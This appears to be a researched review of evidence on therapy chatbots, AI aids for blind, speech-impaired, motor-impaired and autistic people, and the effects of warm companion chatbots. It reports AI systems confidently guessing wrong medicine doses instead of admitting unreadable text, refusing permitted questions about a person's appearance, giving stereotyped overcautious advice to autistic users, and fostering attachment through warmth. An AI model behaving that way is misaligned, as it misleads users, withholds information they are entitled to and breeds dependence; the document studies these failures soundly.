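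A clinical team supervised Therabot during the trial, so its safety record partly reflects their work. The researchers monitored conversations and stepped in 15 times because of concerns about a participant's safety, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, for example when it had given medical advice. If the software detected signs of suicidal thoughts, it also offered a button to call emergency services or a crisis line.

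Slingshot AI reported that its software flagged 76 of 7,493 Ash sessions as possible crises. Clinicians confirmed that all 76 users had been directed to appropriate help. The researchers also checked a random sample of 1,200 sessions for crises the software had missed and found none.

That is a good result, but a sample of 1,200 can't rule out rare failures. By a common rule of thumb, when a sample of n contains no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is 3/n, which here is 0.25%. At that rate, the software would have missed about 18 crises across all the sessions, in addition to the 76 it detected, so it could have missed almost one crisis in five.

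The researchers also gave the model behind Ash ten test messages involving suicidal thoughts, delusions, mania and other problems, and generated 100 replies to each. About 88% of the replies met clinical standards, within the range for human therapists in an earlier study. Each test used a single message, but a real crisis may emerge gradually over a long conversation. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* cites evidence that leading models have substantial gaps in safety and consistency, particularly when a case continues over several exchanges.

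The people most at risk are largely missing from these studies. Limbic's developers excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm, Kuta excluded people in psychiatric treatment, and Hull and colleagues excluded those with active suicidal thoughts or psychosis. ChatGPT and companion apps don't screen users this way, and OpenAI's estimates suggest that many people with suicidal plans confide in ChatGPT.

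Therabot's results therefore provide little evidence about the chatbots most people use. Its developers, quoted in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), wrote that companion chatbots are "not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms". Kuta tested ChatGPT and recorded no safety incidents, but a study of 60 people over three weeks is too small to detect rare harms. *A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support* found that only 18% of studies had a safety protocol for detecting risk.

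### Where therapists are scarce

The main argument for these chatbots is that most people who need treatment don't get it. Jacobson says the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Kuta cites estimates that 23% of people with depression in high-income countries receive minimally adequate treatment, compared with 8% in poorer ones. Where services exist, people often wait more than three months.

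A comparison with a waitlist is closer to the choice faced by someone who would otherwise get no help. A small improvement could be worth having if it costs little and reaches millions of people, even if part of it comes from the expectation of being helped. A chatbot is also available during a panic attack at midnight, when a therapist would be asleep.

The trials, however, were mostly run in richer countries and in China. Of the 39 in Sohn and colleagues' review, ten were American and seven Chinese. The only one from sub-Saharan Africa recruited health workers in Malawi, whether or not they had symptoms. A chatbot developed for American students may not work as well in another language, or for someone who shares a phone with their family.

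Clinicians also worry that a chatbot will delay better care. Students who used Kai became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. This could mean they felt better and no longer needed it, or that some settled for less help than they needed. Shoshani says trauma in particular may require human judgement and specialised treatment. She wants chatbots to handle everyday support while therapists concentrate on harder cases.

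Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist who led the Therabot trial, says that no generative chatbot is ready to work in mental health entirely on its own. Patients "can say anything to it, and it can say anything back", so a team has to be ready to step in. But supervision is hard to provide at scale. If 100,000 people used Therabot and needed help as often as those in the trial, staff would have to intervene about 14,000 times over safety concerns and correct the chatbot another 12,000 times. Places with the fewest therapists would struggle most to find these staff.

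## How do they help disabled people, and where do they fail them?

Aids for disabled people are often easier to test than therapy chatbots, because testers can check their output against a right answer. For example, they can check whether an app correctly reads the dose on a medicine label. Such tests show large gains in speech recognition and smaller, less certain ones in typing by eye movement. The evidence is weaker for aids that interpret faces or give social advice, and disabled people disagree about whether some of these help at all.

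### Describing images for blind people

Be My Eyes started as an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video. Its automated service, Be My AI, and Microsoft's Seeing AI app now use language models that accept images. A user can photograph a tin of soup, hear a description and then ask how much salt the soup contains. Earlier apps could caption a photo but couldn't answer questions about it.

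Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision Americans who used AI to describe images. About 77% used it to identify products at least weekly, and half used sighted human helpers that often. More than half preferred to use only AI when privacy mattered most. Using only AI means that no volunteer sees private documents such as bank statements.

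To test how well such apps work in daily life, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues had 20 blind and low-vision people each use one for two weeks in late 2024 (*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, 2026). The app was modelled on Seeing AI and built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About 92% of its one-sentence descriptions contained no false details. In the team's earlier study of an older captioning system, only 32% of descriptions matched what a person would have said.

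The app did much worse on follow-up questions. The table covers the 549 questions that the photos contained enough information to answer.

| App's response | All questions (549) | Questions about text or graphics (156) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully or partly correct, nothing false | 63% | 41% |
| Fully or partly false | 22% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 11% | 18% |
| Ignored the question or failed to respond | 4% | 6% |

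The errors included wrong medicine doses, cooking times and addresses. When text was unreadable, the app tended to guess confidently instead of asking for a better photo.

Users still gave it average ratings of 4.1 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.8 for trust. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because people often had no way to notice an error. One man asked whether his cheese had blue mould, and the app said no, but a friend who happened to be nearby saw the mould. *SceneScout* (2025) reports a similar problem with descriptions of street photographs. Most were accurate, but the errors were often too plausible to detect without seeing the picture.

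Blind people also can't easily check whether a photo is sharp and well framed. Garg and colleagues tested four models on 1,859 product photos that blind people had taken. The best, GPT-4.1, identified 98% of products in clear photos. It identified 75% when the photo was blurred, badly framed, rotated or otherwise flawed, and 69% when the photo had several flaws. A developer who tested only on clear photos would miss most of these failures. Companies have since released stronger models, so current error rates may be lower.

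Some failures came from the model's rules about sensitive content. In Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' study, the app repeatedly refused to answer one woman's questions about gender and eye colour, although it described other users' appearance and read out a letter with details of a man's salary. These refusals may protect privacy, but they can also keep blind people from information that any sighted person in the room can see.

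### Recognising atypical speech

Standard speech recognisers learn mostly from people with typical speech. In 2019 Google announced Project Euphonia to collect recordings of atypical speech. *Residual Adapters for Parameter-Efficient ASR Adaptation to Atypical and Accented Speech* (2021) reports that the collection has over a million recordings from more than 1,000 people. The speakers' conditions include Down's syndrome, cerebral palsy and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually paralyses the muscles.

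Developers adapt a speech recogniser to the man with cerebral palsy by training it further on recordings of him reading known phrases. The software compares its transcript with the correct text and adjusts its settings to reduce the errors. It keeps most of what it has learned about English and changes how it matches his sounds to words.

Researchers usually report the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

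S is the number of words the software replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added and N the number the person said. If someone says "turn on the kitchen light" and the software writes "turn the chicken light", it has left out one of the five words and replaced another, so the rate is 40%.

A voice assistant can get some words wrong and still be useful because it only has to identify what the user wants. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets* (2021) reports that Google Assistant carried out about 80% of home commands correctly at a word error rate of 15%. For conversation, the researchers set a target word error rate of 20%, assuming listeners could still follow. *EvolveCaptions* (2025) cites work by Tobin and colleagues in which most people needed only three or four minutes of recordings to get usable accuracy.

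Severely impaired speech is harder to recognise. *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025) describes a recogniser for severe dysarthria, a condition in which weak or poorly controlled muscles slur speech. The researchers had few recordings to train it on, so they generated more by making a synthetic voice, based on recordings from before the illness, imitate dysarthric speech. Training on the old, fluent recordings alone didn't help.

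Other developers adapt a speech recogniser to impaired speech in general, so that each user doesn't have to go through recording sessions. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) describes a system that reportedly made about half as many errors as the official baseline in a public challenge.

| System | Unit counted | Error rate before adaptation, or baseline | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
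| Personalised, severe dysarthria (2025) | Words | 65–76% | 18.3% |
| Personalised, severe dysarthria (2025) | Characters | 36–51% | 7.3% |
| Adapted to impaired speech in general (2026) | Characters | 15.3% | 7.8% |

The character error rates look better than the word error rates because one wrong letter makes a whole word count as an error. Word error rates can also mislead, because they count a missing "not", which can reverse an instruction to a carer, the same as a missing "the", which rarely matters. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) concludes that word error rates are not enough to show whether a recogniser is useful. The Euphonia recordings are of people reading prompts aloud, which is easier to transcribe than a conversation. Someone with ALS may also have to record new phrases as their speech changes.

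### Typing whole sentences from initials

Some people with ALS can move only their eyes. They type by looking at letters on a screen, usually at under ten words a minute, while people can speak at up to 190. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's SpeakFaster, which reduces how many letters these users have to type.

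The user types "ishpitb" to say "I saw him play in the bedroom". A language model uses these initials and the conversation so far to suggest five sentences. If none is right, the user can spell out part of a word, such as "bedr", to get new suggestions. If only one word is wrong, such as "backyard" instead of "bedroom", the user can select it to see alternatives that begin with the same letter. If that fails, the user can spell out the whole sentence, so they can still say things the model would never predict.

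Cai and colleagues measured the share of keystrokes saved:

$$\text{saving} = 1 - \frac{\text{keystrokes and selections}}{\text{characters in the finished text}}$$

In simulations with an ideal user, SpeakFaster saved 66% of typing actions, while an ordinary predictive keyboard saved 48%. A 100-character message would take 34 actions with SpeakFaster and 52 with the ordinary keyboard.

Fewer keystrokes don't guarantee faster typing, because reading five sentences takes time. Nineteen people who typed by hand on a phone were 13% faster with SpeakFaster when copying set dialogues but 10% slower when composing their own replies. Eye typing is different, because each letter took one user several seconds. Two men with ALS tested the system:

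| User | Task | Usual keyboard (words per minute) | SpeakFaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | Set dialogues | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| First man | Own replies | 4.4 | 6.4 (not significant) |
| Second man | Own replies | 8.1 | 10.4 |

The second man's result is uncertain because his usual speed came from six months of conversation with relatives and carers, while his SpeakFaster speed came from 27 phrases in test dialogues with a researcher. The first man practised for about four hours beforehand. When he composed his own replies, the feature that replaces one word offered the right word only 21% of the time, compared with 58% in the set dialogues. Cai and colleagues suggest training the model on a user's own vocabulary.

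*Text Typing Using Blink-to-Alphabet Tree for Patients with Neuro-Locomotor Disabilities* describes a system that lets people select letters by blinking and uses a language model to correct the text. In a test with ten participants, the system was 1.4 to 2.3 times as fast as three earlier methods, but the comparison used only four short messages, such as "Hot" and "Curtain".

### Fitting the screen to the hand

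Software can also adapt its layout to how a person moves. Andriella and colleagues point out that systems designed for an "average" user can hide individual differences, and a standard screen of small buttons is a good example. The time it takes to reach a button roughly follows Fitts's law:

$$T = a + b \log_2\left(\frac{D}{W} + 1\right)$$

D is the distance to the button, W is its width, and a and b depend on the person. Suppose a button is 480 pixels away, a is 0.2 seconds for everyone, and b is 0.15 for a typical user and 0.6 for someone with a tremor. Widening the button from 32 to 160 pixels saves the typical user 0.3 seconds (from 0.8 to 0.5) and the person with a tremor 1.2 seconds (from 2.6 to 1.4).

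Wide buttons take up space, so the designer has to move some of them behind a tab, which adds a click. If 70% of tasks need that click, the wide layout takes the typical user 0.85 seconds on average, slightly slower than before. The person with a tremor takes 2.38 seconds, which is still faster than before, so the best layout is different for each of them.

SUPPLE, a research system by Krzysztof Gajos, Jacob Wobbrock and Daniel Weld, automated this kind of choice. One version measured how a person pointed, dragged and clicked, then searched for the layout predicted to be fastest for that person. In their 2008 study, *Improving the Performance of Motor-Impaired Users with Automatically-Generated, Ability-Based Interfaces*, 11 people with motor impairments were 26% faster and made 73% fewer errors with their personal layouts than with the manufacturers' layouts. They also found the personal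 layouts less tiring.

Wobbrock and colleagues later named the approach ability-based design, arguing that software should adjust to what people can do instead of requiring them to buy special equipment. Today's phones offer a simpler form. On an iPhone, a user with a tremor can set how long a touch must last before the phone responds, but has to find the setting and choose the value.

### Reading, remembering and getting started

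For people with dyslexia, the best-established aid is software that reads text aloud. A 2018 meta-analysis by Sarah Wood and colleagues found that having text read aloud improved comprehension among students with reading disabilities, with an average effect size of 0.35. In a 2013 study of text simplification by Luz Rello and colleagues, 47 people with dyslexia found texts easier to read and understand when they could ask for synonyms of a hard word than when software replaced the word automatically.

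Aids for people with memory loss are less developed. *Smart Glasses for Older Adults With Cognitive Impairment* reviewed 13 articles on glasses that help with tasks such as cooking, recognising faces and finding misplaced objects. Many of the devices were bulky prototypes with cameras or sensors attached to the frame.

Many autistic people already use ChatGPT for this kind of support. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,984 social media posts about autism and ChatGPT. Some users who struggled to start tasks pasted in everything they had to do and asked ChatGPT to prioritise it. One user, overwhelmed at a public swimming pool, typed a short plea for help and got useful advice. Others asked it to explain a colleague's vague message or soften their own blunt drafts. The posts show what people use ChatGPT for, but not how common or effective each use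 is.

### The trial of emotion-reading glasses

The best-known trial of an adaptive aid for autistic children tested Superpower Glass, which Catalin Voss, Dennis Wall and colleagues at Stanford University built on Google's smart glasses. The developers' article in IEEE Spectrum, *Upgraded Google Glass Helps Autistic Kids “See” Emotions*, explains how it works. A camera in the glasses sends video to a phone. When the software finds a face, a green box lights up at the edge of the child's view. If it recognises an expression such as anger or happiness, the child sees an emoji or hears the word. The software also compares each relative's face with a record of their neutral expression, so that it doesn't label a grandfather's permanently furrowed brow as anger.

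The trial, published in 2019, included 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12, 63 of them boys. All were receiving applied behaviour analysis, a therapy that teaches skills through repetition and reward. Forty were randomly assigned to use the glasses as well, and the other 31 continued with therapy alone. Psychiatric News' *Smart Glasses May Help Children With Autism Recognize Emotions* (2019) reports that for six weeks families were asked to use the glasses in four 20-minute sessions a week, three at home with relatives and one with the therapist.

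The researchers had four main measures of social skills. Because testing four measures raises the risk of a false positive, they required a p-value below 0.0125 for each instead of the usual 0.05. One measure met this threshold: on the socialisation part of the Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scales, children with the glasses gained 4.58 points more than the others (p = 0.005). That is about 0.3 standard deviations, since the scale has a standard deviation of 15 in the general population. The other three measures also favoured the glasses, but did not meet the threshold.

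The result is promising but uncertain. The Vineland relies on what parents or carers report, and these parents knew which children had the glasses. HCPLive's *Study Explores Efficacy of Wearable Tech for Children with ASD* notes that the trial may have needed twice as many children. The trial also couldn't test whether the gains lasted, because the comparison group got the glasses before anyone could retest them. According to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Superpower Glass Improves Socialization in Children with Autism*, families used the device on half the recommended days, or about four hours in total if each session lasted 20 minutes. MobiHealthNews' *Stanford Medicine licenses Google Glass-based autism tech to Cognoa* mentions one adverse reaction. Google supplied the glasses, and Wall had founded Cognoa, the company that licensed the technology.

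The trial also doesn't show that reading emotions was what helped. Children with the glasses spent extra time playing face-to-face games with their families, and the comparison group had no equivalent activity. The developers said in IEEE Spectrum that "we don't really know why" the system worked. They planned to compare a version that drew attention to faces with one that named emotions. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists that study, *Investigation of Mechanisms of Action in Superpower Glass*, as terminated, with 20 children.

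The FDA gave the technology a "breakthrough" designation in February 2019, which speeds up review but isn't approval. The technology ran on Google's glasses, which the company stopped selling in March 2023 and stopped supporting that September, according to its *Glass Enterprise Edition Announcement FAQ* (2023).

There is still little research on similar tools. In *Augmented Reality and Learning-Cognitive Outcomes in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Fuentes, Gómez and colleagues (2025) found only 12 studies of whether digital overlays help autistic people learn. *Effectiveness of Digital Health Technologies in the Management of Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes one tablet program that greatly improved children's understanding of language, and several others that had no significant effect on their main outcome. The Autism Research Centre's *Smart Glasses* describes a new project in Cambridge that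 is testing whether software can interpret people's thoughts and feelings during conversations. Results are expected in October 2028.

### Helping people understand, or training them to look typical?

Some autistic people and researchers object to the goal of such tools. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) describes two ideas behind the objection. The "double empathy problem" is the view that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, so the difficulty isn't a defect in one side. "Neuronormativity" means treating the majority's behaviour as the correct standard. The objection to glasses that teach an autistic child to read his mother's face, but don't teach her to read his, is that they leave all the work to the child.

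The objection is also about health. Many autistic people mask, or hide their autistic traits to fit in. *Chasing Shadows* (2026) cites research linking masking to worse mental and physical well-being and argues that people often do it because they have to. Tools that reward a child for eye contact could teach masking early. In *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool*, a pilot of the glasses without a comparison group, 12 of 14 families reported more eye contact, which the researchers counted as a benefit.

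Many autistic adults want help with social signals. Drexel University's *'Too Much Going On'* examines 362 forum accounts in which autistic adults discussed expressions, gestures and tone of voice. Many found it exhausting to interpret other people's signals while controlling their own. Someone who asks ChatGPT what a manager's email means may avoid an argument without pretending to be someone else. Some users in Ma and colleagues' study also valued the chatbot because they didn't have to mask with it.

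However, one user came to rely on ChatGPT for every email and felt that algorithms were dealing with people on their behalf, which they called the "ultimate masking".

Whether an aid helps depends largely on who chooses it and what it changes. An adult who uses AI to explain an email can stop at any time, while a six-year-old wears the glasses because his parents and therapist think he should. The trial's main measures all concerned social skills, so they can't show whether the children felt better or were just working harder to please. A fairer trial would also measure strain and well-being, and ask the children about their experience. Developers could also divide the work of communicating more evenly, for example by helping non-autistic colleagues understand a blunt message instead of always rewriting it.

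### Misread faces

Software that recognises emotion from faces must first locate the eyes, brows and mouth, and it can fail at that step. *Toward an Automatic System for Computer-Aided Assessment in Facial Palsy* (Diego Guarin and colleagues, 2020) compared software trained on healthy faces with software trained on photographs of 200 patients with facial palsy, which weakens or paralyses facial muscles. The software trained on patients located patients' features significantly more accurately, though it learned from far fewer images. Without such training, software may mistake a patient's one-sided smile for contempt.

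Parkinson's disease can reduce facial movement so much that a cheerful person looks blank or sad. Linda Tickle-Degnen and Kathleen Doyle Lyons found in 2004 that this "mask" biased even health professionals' impressions of patients' personalities. Software trained on observers' labels would probably reproduce this bias.

Human observers also find autistic people's expressions harder to read. In a 2016 experiment by Rebecca Brewer and colleagues, people recognised emotions less well when autistic people posed them, and autistic observers did no better than others. The expressions seemed to vary from person to person, so a single setting for autistic users might not help. Comparing each face with the person's neutral expression, as Superpower Glass did, would correct for a constant droop or frown, but it can't detect movements the person doesn't make.

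Image descriptions can also be wrong about people. In *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), eight users of Be My AI had trouble with how it described people's identities, particularly gender and age. One suggested that it mention a woman's grey hair instead of calling her older, which would let the listener judge her age.

### Stereotyped advice

Language models can also stereotype people who tell them about a disability. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, collected 345,000 answers from six models to questions with two options, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. Only some versions of the questions mentioned that the user was autistic.

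Across the six models, mentioning autism made advice to decline social invitations about 2.4 times as likely. The largest change was in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gave this advice 74.4% of the time when the user was autistic and 15.5% otherwise. Most of the models also became more likely to advise against dating, confronting people and trying new things. All six models are now old, and several were small, cheap versions, so the figures may not apply to current assistants.

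To check whether stereotypes explained the shift, the researchers also had users directly state a trait stereotypically linked to autism, such as poor social skills. The answers these users got only partly matched the answers to autistic users, so stereotypes can't explain all of the caution.

Cautious advice is sometimes right, and the 11 autistic adults whom the researchers interviewed disagreed about its value. One was glad not to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Another was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out. A third said of this kind of advice, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." But the models had been given only the fact that the user was autistic, not whether that person found parties tiring, so they were applying a guess about autistic people as a group to one person.

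Users would struggle to notice this on their own, because they see only one reply, with sensible-sounding reasons, and not the advice the model would have given somebody else. Several participants found the models condescending when they saw how often the advice changed, but judged them less harshly after reading a model's reasons.

Most participants would still mention their autism, because the replies were often more specific and practical. Some preferred to describe a need instead, or wanted a menu where they could enter their own traits and goals. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) tests instructing models not to push autistic users to behave like everyone else. This could reduce advice to mask autistic traits, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a model from telling users to stay at home.

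### When an aid changes or disappears

Disabled people can lose an aid because of a business decision that has little to do with them. In 2023 Microsoft withdrew Soundscape, an app that used three-dimensional sound to help blind people find their way, though it released the code so that others could continue it. Google's smart glasses kept working after Google ended support, but Google no longer updated them.

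Restricting a technology for safety can also take useful tools away from disabled people. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove estimates of emotion, gender and age from its general face-analysis service, citing privacy and the lack of agreement on what emotions are. It kept the technology available for Seeing AI, its app for blind people, because they might have no other way to get this information.

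Aids that run on a company's servers can also fail without warning. In Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' study, 3% of answerable questions got no response because the connection to GPT-4o failed. During an outage, a person who types with their eyes may have only a slower keyboard. Project Euphonia's open-source toolkit offers some protection, since people can use it to record phrases and train their own speech recogniser, but they need technical skill or a helper who has it.

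### Who designs and tests them?

Disabled people took part in testing nearly all the aids described here, but their role in design varied much more.

| Project | Part in design | Part in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' image app | Two blind people tried it before the study | 20 blind and low-vision people |
| Garg and colleagues' product test | 86 blind and low-vision people described their needs and problems | Photos taken by blind people |
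| SpeakFaster | One co-author, Steve Gleason, has ALS | Two men with ALS, 19 people without disabilities |
| Superpower Glass | Families' comments changed the prototype, and children chose its name | 71 autistic children |
| Wohn and colleagues' study of advice | The lead researcher is autistic and consulted an autism self-advocacy committee | 11 autistic adults |

The studies are small, and their participants aren't always typical. All 20 people in the image study already had experience with such apps, so the results may not apply to someone who has recently lost their sight. *Chasing Shadows* reports that technology research led by neurodivergent people, or based on their own experience, is still relatively scarce.

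Testing a system on people other than its intended users can hide its benefits as well as its harms. If Google had tested SpeakFaster only on the 19 people who typed by hand, it would have found no overall gain in speed and might have abandoned a system that helped both men with ALS type faster.

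## What does prolonged use of a warm, attentive chatbot do to people?

Short daily conversations with a warm chatbot lift people's mood briefly and make them somewhat more attached to it. Over three or four weeks, these conversations don't measurably change the average person's loneliness or mental health. Heavier users tend to be lonelier, but no study has shown that the chatbot is the cause. Evidence of severe harm comes from a small group of people who used chatbots very heavily, and it can't show how common such harm is.

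### Making a chatbot warmer by degrees

Kirk and colleagues ran two trials with 3,534 people to test what they call relationship-seeking behaviour, which includes simulated emotion, humour, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user. They controlled this behaviour by changing the model's internal calculations rather than telling it to be friendly, because the strength of a written instruction is hard to adjust precisely and users can override it.

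A language model represents the text it is working on as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another such list, which pushes these numbers in the direction of a chosen trait. Kirk and colleagues trained one for relationship-seeking on about 10,000 prompts and applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings are open to researchers:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here h is the model's internal state, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. Setting λ to 1 adds the vector and gives the warmest version, 0 leaves the model unchanged, and −1 subtracts the vector and gives the coldest version. In a check with 297 people, the five versions seemed steadily warmer as λ rose, and their replies stayed coherent.

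In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional matters or British politics, and whether the model could access their earlier chats. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered a final survey a month later.

### Attachment without lasting appeal

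The table shows how much higher people's ratings were, on 100-point scales, with the warm versions (λ above 0) than with the cold ones (λ below 0).

| Rating | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 |
| Likeable | 5.4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | 2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | 2.5 |
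| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| More like a friend than a tool | 14.5 |
| AI seems conscious | 11.0 |
| AI really is conscious | 4.9 |

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions, but by the twentieth this gap had shrunk by 62%, to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the cold versions more engaging.

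People did, however, grow more attached. Their sadness at the end of conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Over the same month, people felt less and less understood. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern from addiction research, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less. Some of the sadness may simply have come from the end of a month-long routine, since it also rose among people who talked to the cold versions.

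At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as in the single-conversation trial. That comparison is only suggestive, because participants were not randomly assigned to the two trials.

Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth (a λ of about 0.5), and the warmest version put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched a λ of 0.28, already fairly close to the level at which engagement and attachment peaked.

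To look for signs of dependence, the researchers sorted people by how their ratings changed over the month. In 23% of them, sadness at parting rose while liking fell. This group includes users of the cold versions, so warmth accounts for only part of the 23%. The researchers estimated that giving people a warm version instead of a cold one increased the share showing this pattern by about four percentage points, or one extra person in every 23. For people who also discussed emotional topics, the estimated increase was about nine points, or one in 11. The pattern is an early warning sign, not a diagnosis, and even small changes in someone's ratings could produce it.

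### Mood, health and memory

People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version of the chatbot than to a cold one (2.5 points), but this advantage shrank over the weeks. After a month, the two groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being; confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health (loneliness and social connection; −0.02 to 0.10). Any average effect of warmth on emotional or social health was therefore probably tiny.

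People who discussed emotional matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations). The emotional conversations may not have hurt them, because they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, while those who discussed politics were better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have replaced something more useful.

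These results fit with the trials of therapy chatbots, which mostly helped people who already had symptoms and had an average effect close to zero on depression in the general population. Kirk and colleagues' chatbot was a general model with no training in therapy.

Access to earlier chats had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model, or on their health. It did make them see the model as slightly more like a friend (3.0 points) and AI as slightly more conscious (4.5 points). People noticed the memory, rating it at 84 out of 100 when the model had it and 33 when it didn't. Even without access to past chats, warm versions of the model seemed 13 points more personalised than cold ones.

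### Does it make people less lonely?

Chatbots can briefly relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger online, using YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness scores fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 with the stranger, both about a quarter of a standard deviation. YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier. The groups had only 37 to 58 people each. The researchers excluded about half of the people they recruited, mostly because of a confusing question, but got similar results with them included.

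In a second experiment, people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes every day for a week. They felt less lonely after each session, but *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a review of this research, notes that the benefit did not build up from one day to the next. The chats seem to have helped mainly because people felt heard.

In a longer study described in De Freitas's review, texting daily with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than texting daily with a chatbot. The human pairs had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage.

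*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no overall effect from longer use of a commercial companion. The trial randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, and the brief relief in the 15-minute experiment was smaller than that.

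The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the third. Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted more connection at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, while initial loneliness did not predict this. People who saw it as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends. Their scores on a standard questionnaire about social health showed no such link, so they may have overestimated the benefit.

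### Heavier users

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

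People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers didn't randomise how long people used it. They adjusted for loneliness at the start, which helps, but someone who grew lonelier during the month for another reason, such as a break-up, might have chatted more as a result. The range of use was also narrow, with an average of 5.3 minutes a day overall and 28 for the heaviest user.

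Across all participants, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have come from the season or the holidays.

The results on voice and topic do come from random assignment. For the same amount of use, people who spoke to ChatGPT were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but this advantage faded with longer use. An expressive voice therefore isn't obviously riskier than plain text.

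In Fang and colleagues' study, people assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who could discuss anything. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations increased reliance by 8.6 points, but the two teams measured different things. Kirk and colleagues counted acting on the chatbot's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it, which are more likely when people are already talking about their problems. Fang and colleagues asked about feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being separated from it.

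Some people seemed more susceptible than others. In exploratory analyses, those who had already used companion apps or who trusted ChatGPT more became more dependent. People with a stronger tendency to become attached to others ended up lonelier.

### A year with Character.AI

The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It measured how intensively they used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them.

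People who scored high on these measures at the start tended to score high a year later, and those who scored high at follow-up had slightly lower well-being. Intensive use also predicted more companionship and confiding later, which suggests that some people gradually form a closer relationship with a chatbot than they first sought. Use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later.

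Zhang and colleagues argue that chatbots may lower well-being by taking time away from other people. To estimate this indirect effect, they multiplied two associations, the one between chatbot use and time spent with people in person (d), and the one between that time and well-being (b). For intensity of use:

$$d \times b = -0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.02$$

The units are standard deviations. On a well-being scale with a standard deviation of ten points, a person whose use was one standard deviation above average would score about a quarter of a point lower through this pathway. The figures for companionship and confiding were about the same.

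The paper concludes that less time with people mainly explains the link between chatbot use and well-being, but its estimates don't clearly support this. After the researchers accounted for time with people, an association of −0.06 remained between intensity of use and well-being, more than twice the size of the indirect effect through time with people. The remaining association was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show it was zero.

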